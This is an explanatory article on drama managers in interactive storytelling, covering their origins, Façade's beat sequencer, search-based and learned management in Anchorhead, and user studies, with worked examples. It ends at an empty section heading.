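# Drama managers as a model for supervising character agents in games

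## What a drama manager is and what it supervises

A drama manager is a program that monitors an interactive story and intervenes to achieve the author's goals. Interactive stories include many video games, as well as training simulations and research dramas in which a player takes the part of a character and acts freely. The author's goals are whatever the author wants every playthrough to have, such as an event, an order of events, an ending, or a quality like rising tension. The manager never appears in the story. Riedl and Bulitko (2013), in *Interactive Narrative*, describe it as an omniscient, disembodied program that works mostly by directing the computer-controlled characters and that the player should not notice. Some researchers use the wider term "experience manager", which also covers teaching and training, where the story need not be dramatic.

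In some systems, the supervised characters make few or no decisions of their own. In others, they are character agents, which choose actions based on their own goals, state or prompt. In some recent systems, a large language model writes their dialogue.

### Origins

Brenda Laurel developed the idea of a drama manager in the early 1980s at a research laboratory that the computer scientist Alan Kay ran for the games company Atari. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *1994*, Laurel planned a room of wraparound screens in which a hidden human "Playwright" would change the images and send in live actors to fit the story to what a visitor did. Atari had disbanded the group by early 1984. Laurel's 1986 dissertation made the Playwright a hypothetical computer program, and Joseph Bates's Oz project at Carnegie Mellon University then set out to build such a program. Riedl and Bulitko credit the idea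 to a 1992 article by Bates, while Roberts and Isbell, in *A Survey and Qualitative Analysis of Recent Advances in Drama Management*, credit Laurel. Bates (1993), in *Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Art*, called the system the artist's "emissary" because during play it would have to make decisions that artists normally make with great care.

The Oz group first tried the arrangement with people. In a 1990 experiment, a woman entered a stage set as a bus station, knowing only that she should try to buy a ticket. The improvising actors around her wore headsets, and an offstage director with a graph of possible outcomes gave them instructions. Riedl reports in *A Comparison of Interactive Narrative System Approaches Using Human Improvisational Actors* that participants didn't notice inconsistencies in the actors' behavior, although outside observers were acutely aware of them, and that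 the director sometimes had to be heavy-handed. The evidence was anecdotal, but it suggested that the approach could work.

Riedl and Bulitko illustrate the underlying problem with *Hamlet*. A player takes the role of the prince and kills Claudius in the first act, and Shakespeare's text doesn't cover what the other characters should do next. An author could write a branch for that case and another for the next surprise, but Riedl, Thue and Bulitko point out in *Game AI as Storytelling* that the material at least doubles at every branching point, while each player sees only one branch. Mateas (1999), in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, wrote that "Story is predestination; interaction is freedom." Researchers call this tension between the player's freedom and the author's control the narrative paradox.

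### From strong story to strong autonomy

Designers can let one program decide what the characters do or divide those decisions among many programs. In a strong story system, characters do nothing without the manager's guidance and permission. In a strong autonomy system, each character acts from its own goals and perceptions and has no information about where the plot should go, so any story that results is an "emergent narrative".

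Ruth Aylett, the best-known advocate of emergence, starts *Emergent Narrative, Social Immersion and "Storification"* from a virtual world of Teletubbies, children's television characters whose behavior followed from simple drives such as hunger and curiosity. Aylett's main analogy is football. Nobody scripts a match, yet conflicting aims, a few rules and a time limit often produce a recognizable story, such as a late substitute scoring the winning goal. If stories can arise this way, the game doesn't need to force the player along a fixed plot. Aylett concedes that a story may not emerge, since there are "a lot of very boring football matches", and that a player in the wrong place may miss the interesting part. One remedy is to introduce events that the characters do not control, such as a strange object landing among them.

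At the other end, Tinsley Galyean's 1995 dissertation proposed varying only how the story is presented, so that the same story is told whatever the player does. Kreminski and Mateas, in *A Coauthorship-Centric History of Interactive Emergent Narrative*, trace the earliest academic use of "emergent narrative" to that dissertation, where the term referred to the approach Galyean argued against.

*Towards Integrating Plot and Character for Interactive Drama* (Mateas and Stern, 2000) makes a more detailed case against full autonomy. The right action for a character depends on the state of the whole story, including the other characters and everything that has happened so far. A character that senses only its surroundings lacks that information. Suppose a quarrel between two characters must reveal a secret at a certain moment. If each character pursues only private goals, the author has to tune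 both sets of goals until the revelation "just happens".

Mateas and Stern also doubted the obvious compromise, in which a manager occasionally sends a new goal to an otherwise independent character. This may be enough to start the next scene, but within a scene the manager has to intervene constantly, and each new goal conflicts with those the character is already pursuing, often with unwanted results. Authors can build in special behaviors for the manager to trigger, but the more of these they add, the less autonomous the character is. Mateas and Stern instead had the manager in *Façade*, their drama about a failing marriage, regularly replace the behaviors available to the characters.

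Most systems, however, are hybrids. Riedl calls their characters semi-autonomous and distinguishes orders to "do X" from orders to "avoid doing Y". Arinbjarnar, Barber and Kudenko's *A Critical Review of Interactive Drama Systems* describes a clear example, a ghost story called the Interactive Drama Architecture. Its characters occupy themselves, by drinking for instance, until the director program sends a command, which takes priority over all their other goals. A command can be as loose as "explore" or as exact as having a numbered piece of dialogue with a named person in the library and then running away. This arrangement, in which characters act on their own and a separate component checks or redirects them, is layered control.

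Riedl tested the two approaches in 2010 with people in place of software. Professional actors improvised a murder mystery around a detective who did not know the solution. In some performances, a director froze the action at intervals and whispered a needed fact to one of the suspects. The results suggested that, in ideal systems, guided and unguided stories would be nearly indistinguishable in coherence and character believability, and that guidance might help when the author needs particular things to happen. The experiment was small, with six unguided performances and three guided ones. Practice also made the results harder to interpret, because no troupe reached a conclusion in its first unguided performance but every troupe ended its second with the right culprit. Trained actors are also good at working a whispered fact into a scene, which Mateas and Stern doubted that independent software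 characters could do.

### A story as states and transitions

Treating the story as a transition system makes it easier to specify what a manager can ensure. A world state is an explicit record of what is true in the story at a given moment. The system consists of a set of world states, a starting state, the actions the player may take, the events the system controls, and a set of goal states that count as acceptable endings. Every action or event has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In a version of *Little Red Riding Hood* that Riedl, Thue and Bulitko formalize, the wolf can eat a person only if both are alive and neither has already been eaten. Afterwards, the person is inside the wolf and the wolf is full. One playthrough is a path through the states, and even a finite set of states allows infinitely many paths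 if the story can loop.

In this invented scene, the player is an investigator in a tavern, carrying a pistol. Mara, the innkeeper, is the only person who knows where a stolen ledger is. The author wants the player to find the ledger, and fetching it has the precondition that the player knows its location. The player can also wait in any state.

| State | What is true | What the player may do | What the system may cause |
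|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Mara is alive; the player does not know the place | Shoot Mara (leads to Lost) | Mara tells the player (leads to Told) |
| Told | Mara is alive; the player knows the place | Fetch the ledger (leads to Found); shoot Mara (leads to Told, Mara dead) | Nothing further |
| Told, Mara dead | Mara is dead; the player knows the place | Fetch the ledger (leads to Found) | Nothing further |
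| Found (goal) | The player has the ledger | The scene is over | The scene is over |
| Lost (dead end) | Mara is dead; the player does not know the place | Nothing that helps | Nothing that helps |

A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions and events leads to an acceptable ending. Shooting Mara creates one in Opening, but it doesn't harm the plot in Told, because the secret is already out. The manager therefore has to judge an action by which endings remain reachable afterwards, not by its name. It also has to look at least one player action ahead, because a single shot can turn a sound state like Opening into a dead end.

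### Four interventions

The manager can **instruct** a character, for example by telling Mara to give up the secret now, before the player loses patience. It can **select** what content comes next, for example by opening with a scene at the tavern door in which Mara whispers the location before the player has a pistol. It can **block** an action before it takes effect. In an example from Riedl and Bulitko, the player pulls the trigger and the gun jams. Or it can **repair** the story afterwards, for example by revealing, after Mara dies, that her brother also knows about the ledger.

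Unlike the others, repair can rewrite the table. Once the brother exists and can talk, Lost is no longer a dead end. Riedl and Bulitko call this "accommodation" and describe a new character taking over the dead one's role. The Interactive Drama Architecture similarly creates objects to replace those the player has destroyed. But the repair has to fit what the player has already seen. If the brother swore an hour ago that he knew nothing, the manager must supply a reason for the lie or use another character.

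These moves also differ in how certain their effects are. A guarantee is a property that holds in every playthrough if stated assumptions are true, whereas a tendency only usually holds. A hint creates only a tendency. In the Oz project's manager, as Roberts and Isbell explain it, each important event has a coefficient, and the chance that it comes next is its coefficient divided by the total for all events whose preconditions hold. A hint multiplies one coefficient by a fixed amount. If three events are available, each with a coefficient of 1, a hint that multiplies one coefficient by 4 raises that event's chance from 1/3 to 2/3, so the player still does something else one time in three.

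The jamming gun supports a stronger guarantee, that Mara never dies before she tells the secret. This holds in every playthrough if the manager checks each attack before it takes effect and the world state includes every way Mara can die. If the author forgot that the player can poison the beer, the guarantee no longer holds. Even when it holds, it only keeps the story out of the dead end. A player who sits in the tavern all night never finds the ledger. To guarantee the ending, the author must assume that the player eventually fetches the ledger, or add an event the system controls, such as a stable boy carrying it in. Guaranteeing one exact sequence of events is harder still, and Riedl, Thue and Bulitko consider it impossible while the player is free to act.

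Interventions that are certain to work usually have drawbacks. Roberts and Isbell contrast gentle guidance, which may fail, with heavy-handed moves that succeed but that the player may notice. To get a player into a building, a drama manager might play noises from inside it, which leaves the choice open, or might herd the player through the door. Herding reduces player agency, the power to act freely and affect the story. Researchers later measured this trade-off between certainty and agency by running different managers on the same story.

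### Characters played by language models

In the older systems, authors usually wrote the characters' actions and lines in advance. The couple in *Façade* speak only pre-recorded phrases, and the program sorts whatever the player types or does into 36 acts, such as flirting or apologizing (Mateas and Stern, 2003, *Integrating Plot, Character and Natural Language Processing in the Interactive Drama Façade*).

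A large language model, by contrast, is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece (a word or part of one), picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats. To have it play Mara, a developer writes a prompt that describes who she is, what she knows and how she talks, and appends the conversation so far. The model then produces her next line. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces, there are 10^100 possible strings of twenty pieces. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list.

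Mara can now answer anything the player types. She can also mention a sister in the next village, name the wrong hiding place, or offer to walk the player to the ledger, and the table has no entry for any of this. If she names the wrong place, the player believes something false, a state the author never wrote down. The author did plan for "Mara tells the player", which used to be one event with one known effect. Now thousands of sentences would count as telling, and others give away half the secret, so some component has to read her words and decide which transition, if any, has occurred, and it can be wrong.

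Physical actions are easier to contain than dialogue. If the model writes that Mara draws a knife, no knife appears unless the game's code provides for one, and developers can restrict her to a menu of permitted actions. Restricting her dialogue in the same way would defeat the purpose of using the model. Dialogue can also change the story by itself, since a player who has heard the secret can't be made to forget it.

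A drama manager can still make all four interventions with such a character, but they work differently. It instructs Mara by adding a sentence to her prompt, which the model will probably follow. It selects by choosing which scene description the model receives next. To block a line, it has to read the line and reject it before the player sees it. To repair the story, it might add the sister Mara has just invented to the world state and decide whether the sister knows where the ledger is.

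## Façade: choosing the next scene for two scripted characters

*Façade* is a one-act interactive drama, about twenty minutes long, that Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern released in July 2005. The player is an old college friend of Grace and Trip who comes over for drinks on the evening their marriage breaks down. The player can walk around the apartment, pick things up, hug or kiss either host, and type anything at any moment, even while one of them is talking. More than 150,000 people had downloaded it by the time Mateas and Stern described how they made it in *Writing Façade* (2008).

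The main authorial goal is for tension to rise to a crisis and a climax and then fall, whichever of the couple's quarrels come up. The program therefore needs only a small world state, which records the tension level, whose side the player seems to be on, which sore subjects have come up, and how far each spouse has come to understand the marriage. The program uses these values to pick one of five endings. Grace or Trip may reveal a secret and leave, both may be too afraid to do anything, or they may learn enough about each other to stay together.

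### From lines to beats

The smallest unit of the drama is the joint dialogue behavior, an exchange of one to five lines between Grace and Trip that lasts a few seconds. Each one includes code for both characters' performances, so Grace has a look and a gesture to accompany Trip's bragging. Mateas and Stern wrote these exchanges in ABL (A Behavior Language), a programming language they developed for the project, in which a character pursues goals by running several short procedures at once. Their paper *Structuring Content in the Façade Interactive Drama Architecture* reports a total of about 2,500 joint dialogue behaviors, each with 40 to 200 lines of code.

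A beat is about a minute of drama on one topic, made up of 10 to 100 joint behaviors. Playwrights use the word for a single action and the reaction to it, so *Façade*'s beats are unusually large. In the beat about drinks, Trip brings up the subject and proposes something fancy, Grace undercuts him by proposing something plain, and both respond to whatever the player decides. They pause between these steps to let the player speak, but the beat runs to its end even if the player says nothing.

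When the player speaks, pieces of code called handlers change the running order. The program first sorts the typed text into one or more discourse acts, of which the finished version has about 30. The current beat then determines what the act means. Just after Trip has offered a martini, "yes", "sweet!", "thanks" and a hug all count as agreement. Trip has replies ready for only five kinds of answer: agreement, refusal, a request for a fancy drink, a request for a plain one, and anything that doesn't answer the question.

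If the player mentions divorce at this point, it triggers a short exchange about divorce, which Mateas and Stern wrote to fit into almost any beat. Trip then goes back to the drinks with a line written for the purpose. About a third of all the joint behaviors belong to such insertions. Mateas and Stern also marked a "gist point" in each step of a beat. If the player interrupts before that point, the characters later repeat the step in different words. If the player interrupts after it, they move on.

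### How the sequencer picks a beat

The drama manager is the layer above the beats, and it has one job, which is to select the next beat when the current one finishes or breaks off. For each beat, the authors wrote down a precondition, a priority, a weight and an effect on tension. As Mateas and Stern set out the procedure in 2003, the sequencer does the following:

1. It drops every beat that the player has already seen or whose precondition is false.
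2. Of the rest, it keeps only those with the highest priority.
3. It scores each remaining beat by how well its effect on tension fits the curve the authors drew.
4. It multiplies each score by the beat's weight.
5. It draws one beat at random, with chances proportional to the results.

To calculate the fit, the sequencer first works out how much the next beat should change the tension. It subtracts the present tension from the target for the current stretch of the curve, then divides the result by the number of beats left in that stretch. A candidate beat scores 1/e^d, where d is the distance between the desired change and the change that beat would make. A perfect fit scores 1, and each point of distance divides the score by e, about 2.72.

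The numbers in this example are invented, but the three candidate beats are real. Tension is 4 and the target is 10, with three beats left to reach it, so the next beat should ideally add (10 − 4)/3 = 2 points. Three unused beats have their preconditions met and tie for the highest priority. The Italy beat has a weight of 3 because the player has mentioned Italy; otherwise its weight would be 1.

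| Beat | Change in tension | Distance from +2 | Score | Weight | Score × weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument over redecorating | +2 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 | 45% |
| Argument over the Italy vacation | +1 | 1 | 0.368 | 3 | 1.104 | 49% |
| Phone call from the parents | 0 | 2 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.135 | 6% |

The redecorating quarrel fits the curve perfectly, but the Italy scene is slightly more likely to be chosen. If the player had never mentioned Italy, that scene's chance would have been about 24%. Players of *Façade* influence the plot by shifting these odds, without seeing a menu of options.

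A beat can start only if its precondition is true according to the world state. The tension curve only makes some beats more likely than others, because the sequencer draws at random and its formula compares the candidates only with one another. If all three beats missed the desired change by five points more, every score would shrink by the same factor and the chances would stay the same, so the sequencer would still pick one of them as readily as before, despite the worse fit.

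Mateas and Stern therefore had the program separately track the gap between the actual and ideal tension. During development, they took a large gap, or a moment when no beat qualified, as a sign that they needed to write more beats. The sequencer also chooses only one beat at a time, whereas some other managers search through possible future events before acting.

### Who is in control during a beat

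The drama manager does nothing while a beat is running. Mateas and Stern write that it "lies dormant most of the time". A playthrough contains about 15 of the 27 beats, so the manager makes roughly 15 decisions in twenty minutes. Its options are more limited than this number suggests, because four of the 27 beats cover the player's arrival and the greetings, and five are alternative endings.

Between one choice of beat and the next, everything depends on the authored behaviors and handlers inside the beat. Mateas and Stern divided the work this way because choosing single lines takes detailed logic that differs by context. They judged that a general rule for it would need something close to common-sense reasoning about people. The relationships between whole beats are simple enough for a few annotations to handle.

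The characters have little independence either. Trip may keep mixing drinks through several beats or fiddle with a fortune-telling toy, and these habits do a lot to make him look alive, but they account for only about 1% of the joint behaviors. Most of the time the two characters perform together from shared code. In *EP 8.5*, a section of a book on digital fiction, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) calls this a surprisingly radical step for its field. Earlier projects had built each character as a separate entity, which made it hard to get two characters to do anything together.

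*Façade* is thus a weak test of layered control. Grace and Trip have no plans of their own that could conflict with the manager's, so the manager never has to block or dissuade them. Of the four interventions, the manager uses only selection, and the beat it selects gives the characters their instructions.

The player is the only participant who can act against the story, and Mateas and Stern chose to limit their own control over it. Grace and Trip will cover for a rude or erratic guest for a while, but if the behavior goes on too long, they throw the guest out and the drama ends early. *Build It to Understand It* (Mateas and Stern, 2005) defends this as a necessary consequence of real agency, arguing that players who have the means to ruin the evening should be free to do so. The authorial goal therefore holds only for players who cooperate to some degree.

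Façade can continue with very little cooperation from the player. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 8.6*, reprints part of a session in which someone played as a zombie, doing ordinary things like answering the phone but typing only "Brains!" Trip's mother, who was on the phone, decided that she had the wrong number, and the evening continued.

### When the program misread the player

Mateas and Stern estimated that the program failed to understand about 30% of what players typed. Mehta, Dow and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating a Conversation-Centered Interactive Drama*, checked this estimate against logs from twelve players, who each played three times. The program identified the right discourse act for 73% of utterances. It chose a wrong one for 9%, recognized nothing in 7%, and produced two contradictory readings for 3%. Typing problems, such as misspellings, accounted for another 5%. The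 researchers then replayed the odd moments on video and asked the players what they had thought was going on.

Players often didn't notice the program's failures, or they explained them away. When the program can't find a good interpretation of what a player says, Grace or Trip deflects with something like "Yeah… As I was saying…", and players took this to mean that the two were preoccupied or didn't want to discuss the subject. When the program runs out of material on a topic, a character snaps at the player for harping on it, and players explained this away too. One player who got this response about Italy concluded that something atrocious must have happened there.

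Players were much less forgiving when a character acted on a misinterpretation of their words. One player suggested that the couple should talk in private, and Grace protested that she was not uncommunicative. The program had matched the remark to the nearest topic it could recognize, and Grace's reply made the mistake obvious. Players were even more frustrated when the program interpreted a remark as its opposite. This happened when it found both a positive and a negative act in the same sentence, because the next stage of processing gives priority to negative acts, which make for better drama.

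Timing could produce a similar result. In one session, Trip said something and the player began typing "ok". Before the player finished, Grace asked whether the player blamed her for everything, and the program took the "ok" as a yes to Grace. Errors about who was being addressed affected only 1% of turns, but they badly disrupted the conversation.

Mehta and colleagues recommended that the program discard contradictory readings and have the characters deflect instead of guessing. They did not test the change, but their interviews support it. The damage from an error depended less on whether the program had understood the player than on how confidently the characters acted on its interpretation. A misreading can also outlast the conversation, because handlers adjust the player's standing with Grace or Trip according to the discourse act they receive. If the program takes a compliment for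 an insult, the error enters the world state, and later preconditions and weights rely on it.

Some of Façade's inappropriate replies even helped the drama. Knickmeyer and Mateas's *Preliminary Evaluation of the Interactive Drama Facade* reports on eight people who each played twice and commented on recordings of their sessions. Six enjoyed it and wanted to play again. Four players received an inappropriate reply that happened to reveal some of the couple's history, which they then decided to pursue. All eight at some point responded to an inappropriate reply with sympathy for a character or irritation at the character's personality, as if Grace or Trip were at fault rather than the program.

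Replacing typing with menus prevents the program from misreading players. *Playing with Words* (Sali, 2012) reports a study in which 35 students played the original game and two menu versions, one listing complete sentences and the other short summaries of possible responses. Each menu option led directly to the correct discourse act. The students still enjoyed the typed version most, and 54% found it the most engaging, although they found it the hardest and felt they had the least influence over the story. The menus also limited players to speaking at fixed moments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of misreading.

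Pace also affected how much players enjoyed the game. Some players in the 2007 study had compared the conversation to a runaway train. In a second experiment, Sali tested a version that paused as soon as the player started to type, and participants enjoyed it more than the original.

These studies were small, and Mateas took part in the first two and supervised the third. They are still useful evidence that players will forgive a character who seems distracted, and that many would rather risk a misunderstanding than choose from a list.

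### What the authors thought had worked

Mateas and Stern also estimated that *Façade* gave players the response they should get, one that was immediate, meaningful and specific to the situation, about 25% of the time. About 40% of the time, the response was only partly adequate because it was more generic or came late. Another 25% of the time it was shallower still, and in the remaining 10% there was little or no reaction. These figures are the developers' own judgments, not measurements. Sometimes they limited responses deliberately because they had to funnel the conversation to keep the story moving, but more often they hadn't written enough material.

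They were more disappointed with the plot. In 2003 they had expected the manager to choose from about 200 beats, but each took so long to write that they finished only 27, and they concluded that they had not taken full advantage of the drama manager. Thousands of orderings are possible, but few differ in any way that matters, because the authors made the quarrels almost entirely independent of one another. For example, the argument about Italy is the same whether or not the one about redecorating has already happened.

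That independence also explains why *Façade* has so little trouble with dead ends. The quarrel over drinks doesn't depend on anything the player can destroy, whereas the ledger plot depended on Mara. Mateas and Stern got this robustness by choosing a story with very little plot, and they accepted that the player would therefore have less influence over its overall course.

They also criticize the game for hiding the scores that drive the drama inside the characters' heads. Players often couldn't tell how they were doing, especially in the second half, when their remarks are supposed to help the couple understand themselves. They add that because players could type anything, and the subject was as large as a failing marriage, players expected far more intelligence than the characters had.

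Mateas and Stern thought the layers worked well together. It also helped that the two characters could keep a scene going without the player and were self-absorbed enough to ignore a remark believably.

### Closed content and its price

Unlike a Mara run by a language model, Trip can't invent anything, because the program can only choose which of his recorded lines to play and in what order. In the authors' words, *Façade* "is not generating sentences – although it is generating sequences." No character will ever say an unwritten line, whatever the player types and however badly the program misreads it. This guarantee doesn't depend on the drama manager, and it would hold even if the sequencer picked beats at random.

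The guarantee doesn't cover whether a line fits the moment. Grace's protest that she is not uncommunicative was a good line in the wrong place. To reduce such mismatches, Façade has three to five versions of most exchanges, for different levels of tension and different player loyalties, and two to four alternative wordings of each version.

The drinks beat shows how much work this takes. Two levels of tension and three possible loyalties make six situations, which Mateas and Stern cut to four by merging some and ruling out others. Even so, their printed script for just two steps of the beat, each meant to last at most ten seconds, is well over a hundred lines long.

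Mateas and Stern estimated that writing and programming this material took about three person-years, not counting the time they spent building the system. That is about one person-year for every seven minutes of a playthrough, and any one playthrough shows at most a quarter of what they made. In a later comment on Wardrip-Fruin's text, Stern gave a lower figure of less than two person-years for the beats, out of six for the whole project. He thought that two trained people could by then produce another drama of the same size in under a year.

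In the same discussion, the game developer Richard Evans said the industry's most common complaint was that *Façade* delivered too little drama for the effort. Evans blamed the characters' lack of autonomy, arguing that characters who made their own choices within a scene would produce variations that nobody had to write. Stern agreed that the effort was a problem but not that lack of autonomy caused it, though he still wanted more autonomous behavior in future projects.

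Wardrip-Fruin suggested a different way to reduce the authoring work. If the characters' lines had appeared as text, the program could have built them from smaller pieces and adjusted the wording by rule. But *Façade* would have lost the voice acting that makes Grace and Trip so uncomfortable to be around.

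## Anchorhead: searching for the best intervention

A search-based drama manager looks further ahead than *Façade*'s sequencer. After each important event, it projects the ways the story could continue, scores them, and makes the intervention with the best average result. Joseph Bates proposed this in 1992, and Peter Weyhrauch, another member of the Oz group, developed it in his 1997 dissertation using a small mystery called *Tea for Three*. Nelson and Mateas tried the method on a larger story in *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead* (2005).

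*Anchorhead* is a text-based horror game by Michael Gentry. The player arrives in a secretive town where her husband has inherited a mansion. Nelson and Mateas adapted the second day of the story, which has two subplots, each with its own ending. In one, a shopkeeper opens a puzzle box that the player found in a hidden safe. The lens inside fits a telescope, through which the player sees an evil god approaching on a comet. In the other, she gives liquor to a homeless man who knows the family's secrets, and he eventually gives her a key to the sewers, where a book explains the rest.

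### What the manager sees and can change

The manager represents the story as a series of plot points, the events that the author thinks it needs to track. The *Anchorhead* model has 29. Each has preconditions, so the player can open the safe only after she has discovered it and learned the combination. The game doesn't report the small steps between plot points to the manager. When the player enters a room, searches the shelves and pulls out a book, the game reports only that she has found the safe.

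The manager can respond by causing a plot point, for example by having the homeless man volunteer something about his past. It can hint at one, deny one for the rest of the game, or deny one temporarily and re-enable it later. It can also end the game or do nothing. To cause or hint at a plot point, the manager often instructs a character. Denying a plot point blocks an action by changing the world before the player attempts it. For example, the manager can turn the bookcase that hides the safe into an ordinary one, as long as the player hasn't found the safe.

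Nelson and Mateas had to restrict some moves by location, because the homeless man can't raise a subject while the player is across town. They also warned against permanent denials. A denial might improve 90% of the likely continuations, but if the player then takes one of the others, the manager can't undo the denial.

### Calculating the best move

The author expresses story preferences as an evaluation function, which gives every completed story a score. For *Anchorhead*, this is a weighted sum of seven features, each between 0 and 1. Three reward stories in which consecutive events share a location, share a topic, or follow from something that gave the player a reason to act. Two reward mixing the subplots early and sticking to one later. The last two concern the manager itself. "Choices" measures how many plot points the player could bring about next, and "manipulativity" penalizes interventions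 that she is likely to notice.

The manager also needs a player model, which predicts what the player will do. Weyhrauch used the Oz project's weighted chances, in which every plot point has the same weight until the manager hints at it.

If h is the story so far, a is a move by the manager and p is the plot point that follows, the value of the story so far is:

V(h) = the maximum over a of Σ P(p | h, a) × V(h, a, p)

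The sum runs over every plot point that could come next, and P is its probability under the player model. For a finished story, V is the author's score. The calculation therefore starts from the endings and works backward, averaging over the player's possible steps and taking the manager's best option. Chess programs do something similar, but they assume that the opponent always picks the move that is worst for the program.

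In this example, which uses invented numbers, two plot points remain: finding the observatory and opening the puzzle box. A player who has seen that the telescope lacks a lens has a reason to care about the lens in the box, so finding the observatory first scores 0.9 and opening the box first scores 0.4. If the player never opens the box, the story scores 0.2. The manager can hint at the observatory, which triples its weight but carries a penalty of 0.05 for manipulation. Or it can close the shop, with a penalty of 0.10, and reopen it later, with a further penalty of 0.05.

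| First move | Player's next step, according to the model | Second move | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Observatory 50%, box 50% | Nothing | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 |
| Hint at the observatory | Observatory 75%, box 25% | Nothing | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.725 |
| Close the shop | Observatory 100% | Reopen it | 0.9 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.75 |
| Close the shop | Observatory 100% | Nothing | 0.2 − 0.10 = 0.10 |

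The manager works backward, starting by comparing the last two rows. Reopening the shop is clearly better than leaving it closed, so closing it now is worth 0.75, slightly more than the hint.

That ranking depends on the player model. If real players took the hint nine times out of ten, the hint would be worth 0.80 and be the best move. If they ignored it, it would be worth 0.60, less than doing nothing.

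### How the search performed

A complete search is impractical for a sizable story because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially. For *Tea for Three*, Weyhrauch used symmetries to fit all the results into a table of about 2.7 million entries. Nelson and Mateas estimated that their one day of *Anchorhead* would need at least hundreds of millions of entries. They therefore used another of Weyhrauch's methods, which needs less computation. It searches a few moves ahead, completes the story at random many times from there, and averages the scores.

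In *Tea for Three*, this shortcut had worked almost as well as the complete search. The average managed story scored higher than 97% of stories without a manager. In *Anchorhead*, with two seconds of computing per decision, the figure was only 64%, whether the simulated player followed hints or ignored them.

Nelson and Mateas then gave the manager far more power, with moves to cause, temporarily deny and re-enable every plot point, though the real game couldn't plausibly carry out many of these moves. The stories were worse than with no manager. A complete search could not have produced this result, because doing nothing was always an option.

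The shortcut fails because it assumes that the manager will make no further moves after the search stops. A temporary denial is useful only if the manager later reverses it at the right time. Weyhrauch's method partly allows for this by letting denied plot points occur in the random completions. But with this method, a search that stopped after the first move in the example above would treat the box as available in either order. It would value closing the shop at 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55, which deducts 0.10 for the denial but includes none of its benefit.

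### Learning in advance

In *Reinforcement Learning for Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management*, Nelson, Roberts and colleagues (2006) moved most of the computing to before the game starts. Their program simulated many thousands of stories and learned to estimate the final score from any partial story. During play, the manager picks the move that leads to the highest estimate.

They also changed the simulated player used in training. It now sometimes steered toward situations the manager rated poorly and sometimes toward ones the manager rated highly, instead of exploring at random. The table gives the percentage of unmanaged stories that the average managed story outscored. The *Anchorhead* column covers one subplot.

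| Method | *Tea for Three* | *Anchorhead* subplot |
|---|---|---|
| Search with random completions | 96.3% | 42.5% |
| Learning with a random player | 81.2% | 80.4% |
| Learning with a partly hostile player | 91.3% | 82.8% |

Search still did best on the simple story, but on the *Anchorhead* subplot it did worse than an average unmanaged story. Training with a partly hostile player helped, even though the researchers tested every version with a random player. Their explanation is that a hostile player forces the manager to avoid situations in which the story is easy to ruin. Of the three training mixtures they compared, the one with a player who always cooperated gave the worst results.

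None of the methods did particularly well on the full second day, with both subplots. When Nelson and colleagues added the implausibly powerful moves, the learned manager scored consistently high, but did so by forcing nearly the same story every time.

### Aiming for a range of stories

A manager that always produces the highest-scoring story gives people little reason to play again. *Targeting Specific Distributions of Trajectories in MDPs* (Roberts, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) therefore replaces the single best score with a target for how often each story should occur over many playthroughs. To reach the target, the manager chooses its moves at random with calculated probabilities. Suppose that finding the safe is the player's next step 80% of the time after a hint and 40% of the time without one. If the target is 60%, the manager should give the hint in half of the playthroughs. It can't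 reach 90%, because no mixture of the two moves goes above 80%.

There are too many possible stories to calculate these proportions for all of them, so the program works from a sample and needs a fallback for when the player takes the story outside that sample. For *Anchorhead*, the target excluded stories that scored below 0.55. Almost no stories scored that low when the fallback was a short search, but if the program did nothing instead, poor stories were more common than with no manager.

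Later work made the targets easier to write and to reach. *Authorial Idioms for Target Distributions in TTD-MDPs* (Roberts, Bhat and colleagues, 2007) let game authors supply a few model stories instead of a formula. *A globally optimal algorithm for TTD-MDPs* (Bhat, Roberts and colleagues, 2007) presented a method that provably gets as close to the target distribution as possible. This guarantee concerns frequencies over many playthroughs, so a particular player can still get a bad story.

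Nelson and Mateas defended the original approach in *Another Look at Search-Based Drama Management* (2008), although both had also worked on the targeted version. They showed that search could handle *Anchorhead*, even with the powerful moves that had made it fail in 2005, if the program had about a minute to compute between plot points.

Nelson and Mateas also argued that random variety is different from player agency. With the powerful moves, both kinds of manager intervened about 15 times in a story of only 16 plot points. The targeted version forced a different story each time, but the player had almost no influence over which one. When they raised the weight of "choices" from 15% to 50% of the total score, both managers intervened about five times. The original approach can therefore preserve player agency, but only to the extent that the author's formula measures and rewards it.

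### Twenty-two human players

All of these results came from simulated players. In *Drama Management and Player Modeling for Interactive Fiction Games*, Sharma, Ontañón and colleagues tested a manager called C-DraGer on people. They rebuilt part of *Anchorhead* as a game in which players choose from numbered actions, and recruited 22 people, nine of whom had little or no experience with games. Everyone played once with the manager and once without, and the researchers balanced which version came first.

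C-DraGer has 28 possible moves, including doing nothing, and searches five steps ahead, counting its own moves and the player's. Its scores combine the author's rules with a prediction of what the current player will enjoy. It bases the prediction on how earlier players who behaved similarly rated each plot point. The more confident those players were in their ratings, the more weight the prediction gets.

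The inexperienced players benefited most. Several got lost without the manager, and one asked to quit. Experienced players found some hints too obvious. One man tried to reach the same ending again in his second game, but C-DraGer blocked it, predicting that he might dislike it. He felt manipulated and said he would play similar games again "if there are no deniers". C-DraGer steered another player away from an ending he had disliked, and he preferred the one he got instead.

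C-DraGer predicted players' interests poorly. Three of the four groups of features had almost no correlation with players' ratings, and the fourth, a record of the manager's own moves, had a correlation of only 0.26. Part of the problem was that the manager's help changed the interests it was trying to predict. One player enjoyed working out a challenge, so C-DraGer guided a similar player toward it with hints, and the hints made the challenge less interesting.

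Sharma and colleagues concluded that the manager improved the experience, especially for beginners. Their evidence was mainly interviews and observation. Before the interviews, they told players which game had included the manager, which may have influenced the answers. The study supports the claim that timely hints help people who are stuck, but it doesn't show that choosing those hints by search works better than a simple rule, such as giving one whenever the player stops making progress.

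### A better average, not a guarantee

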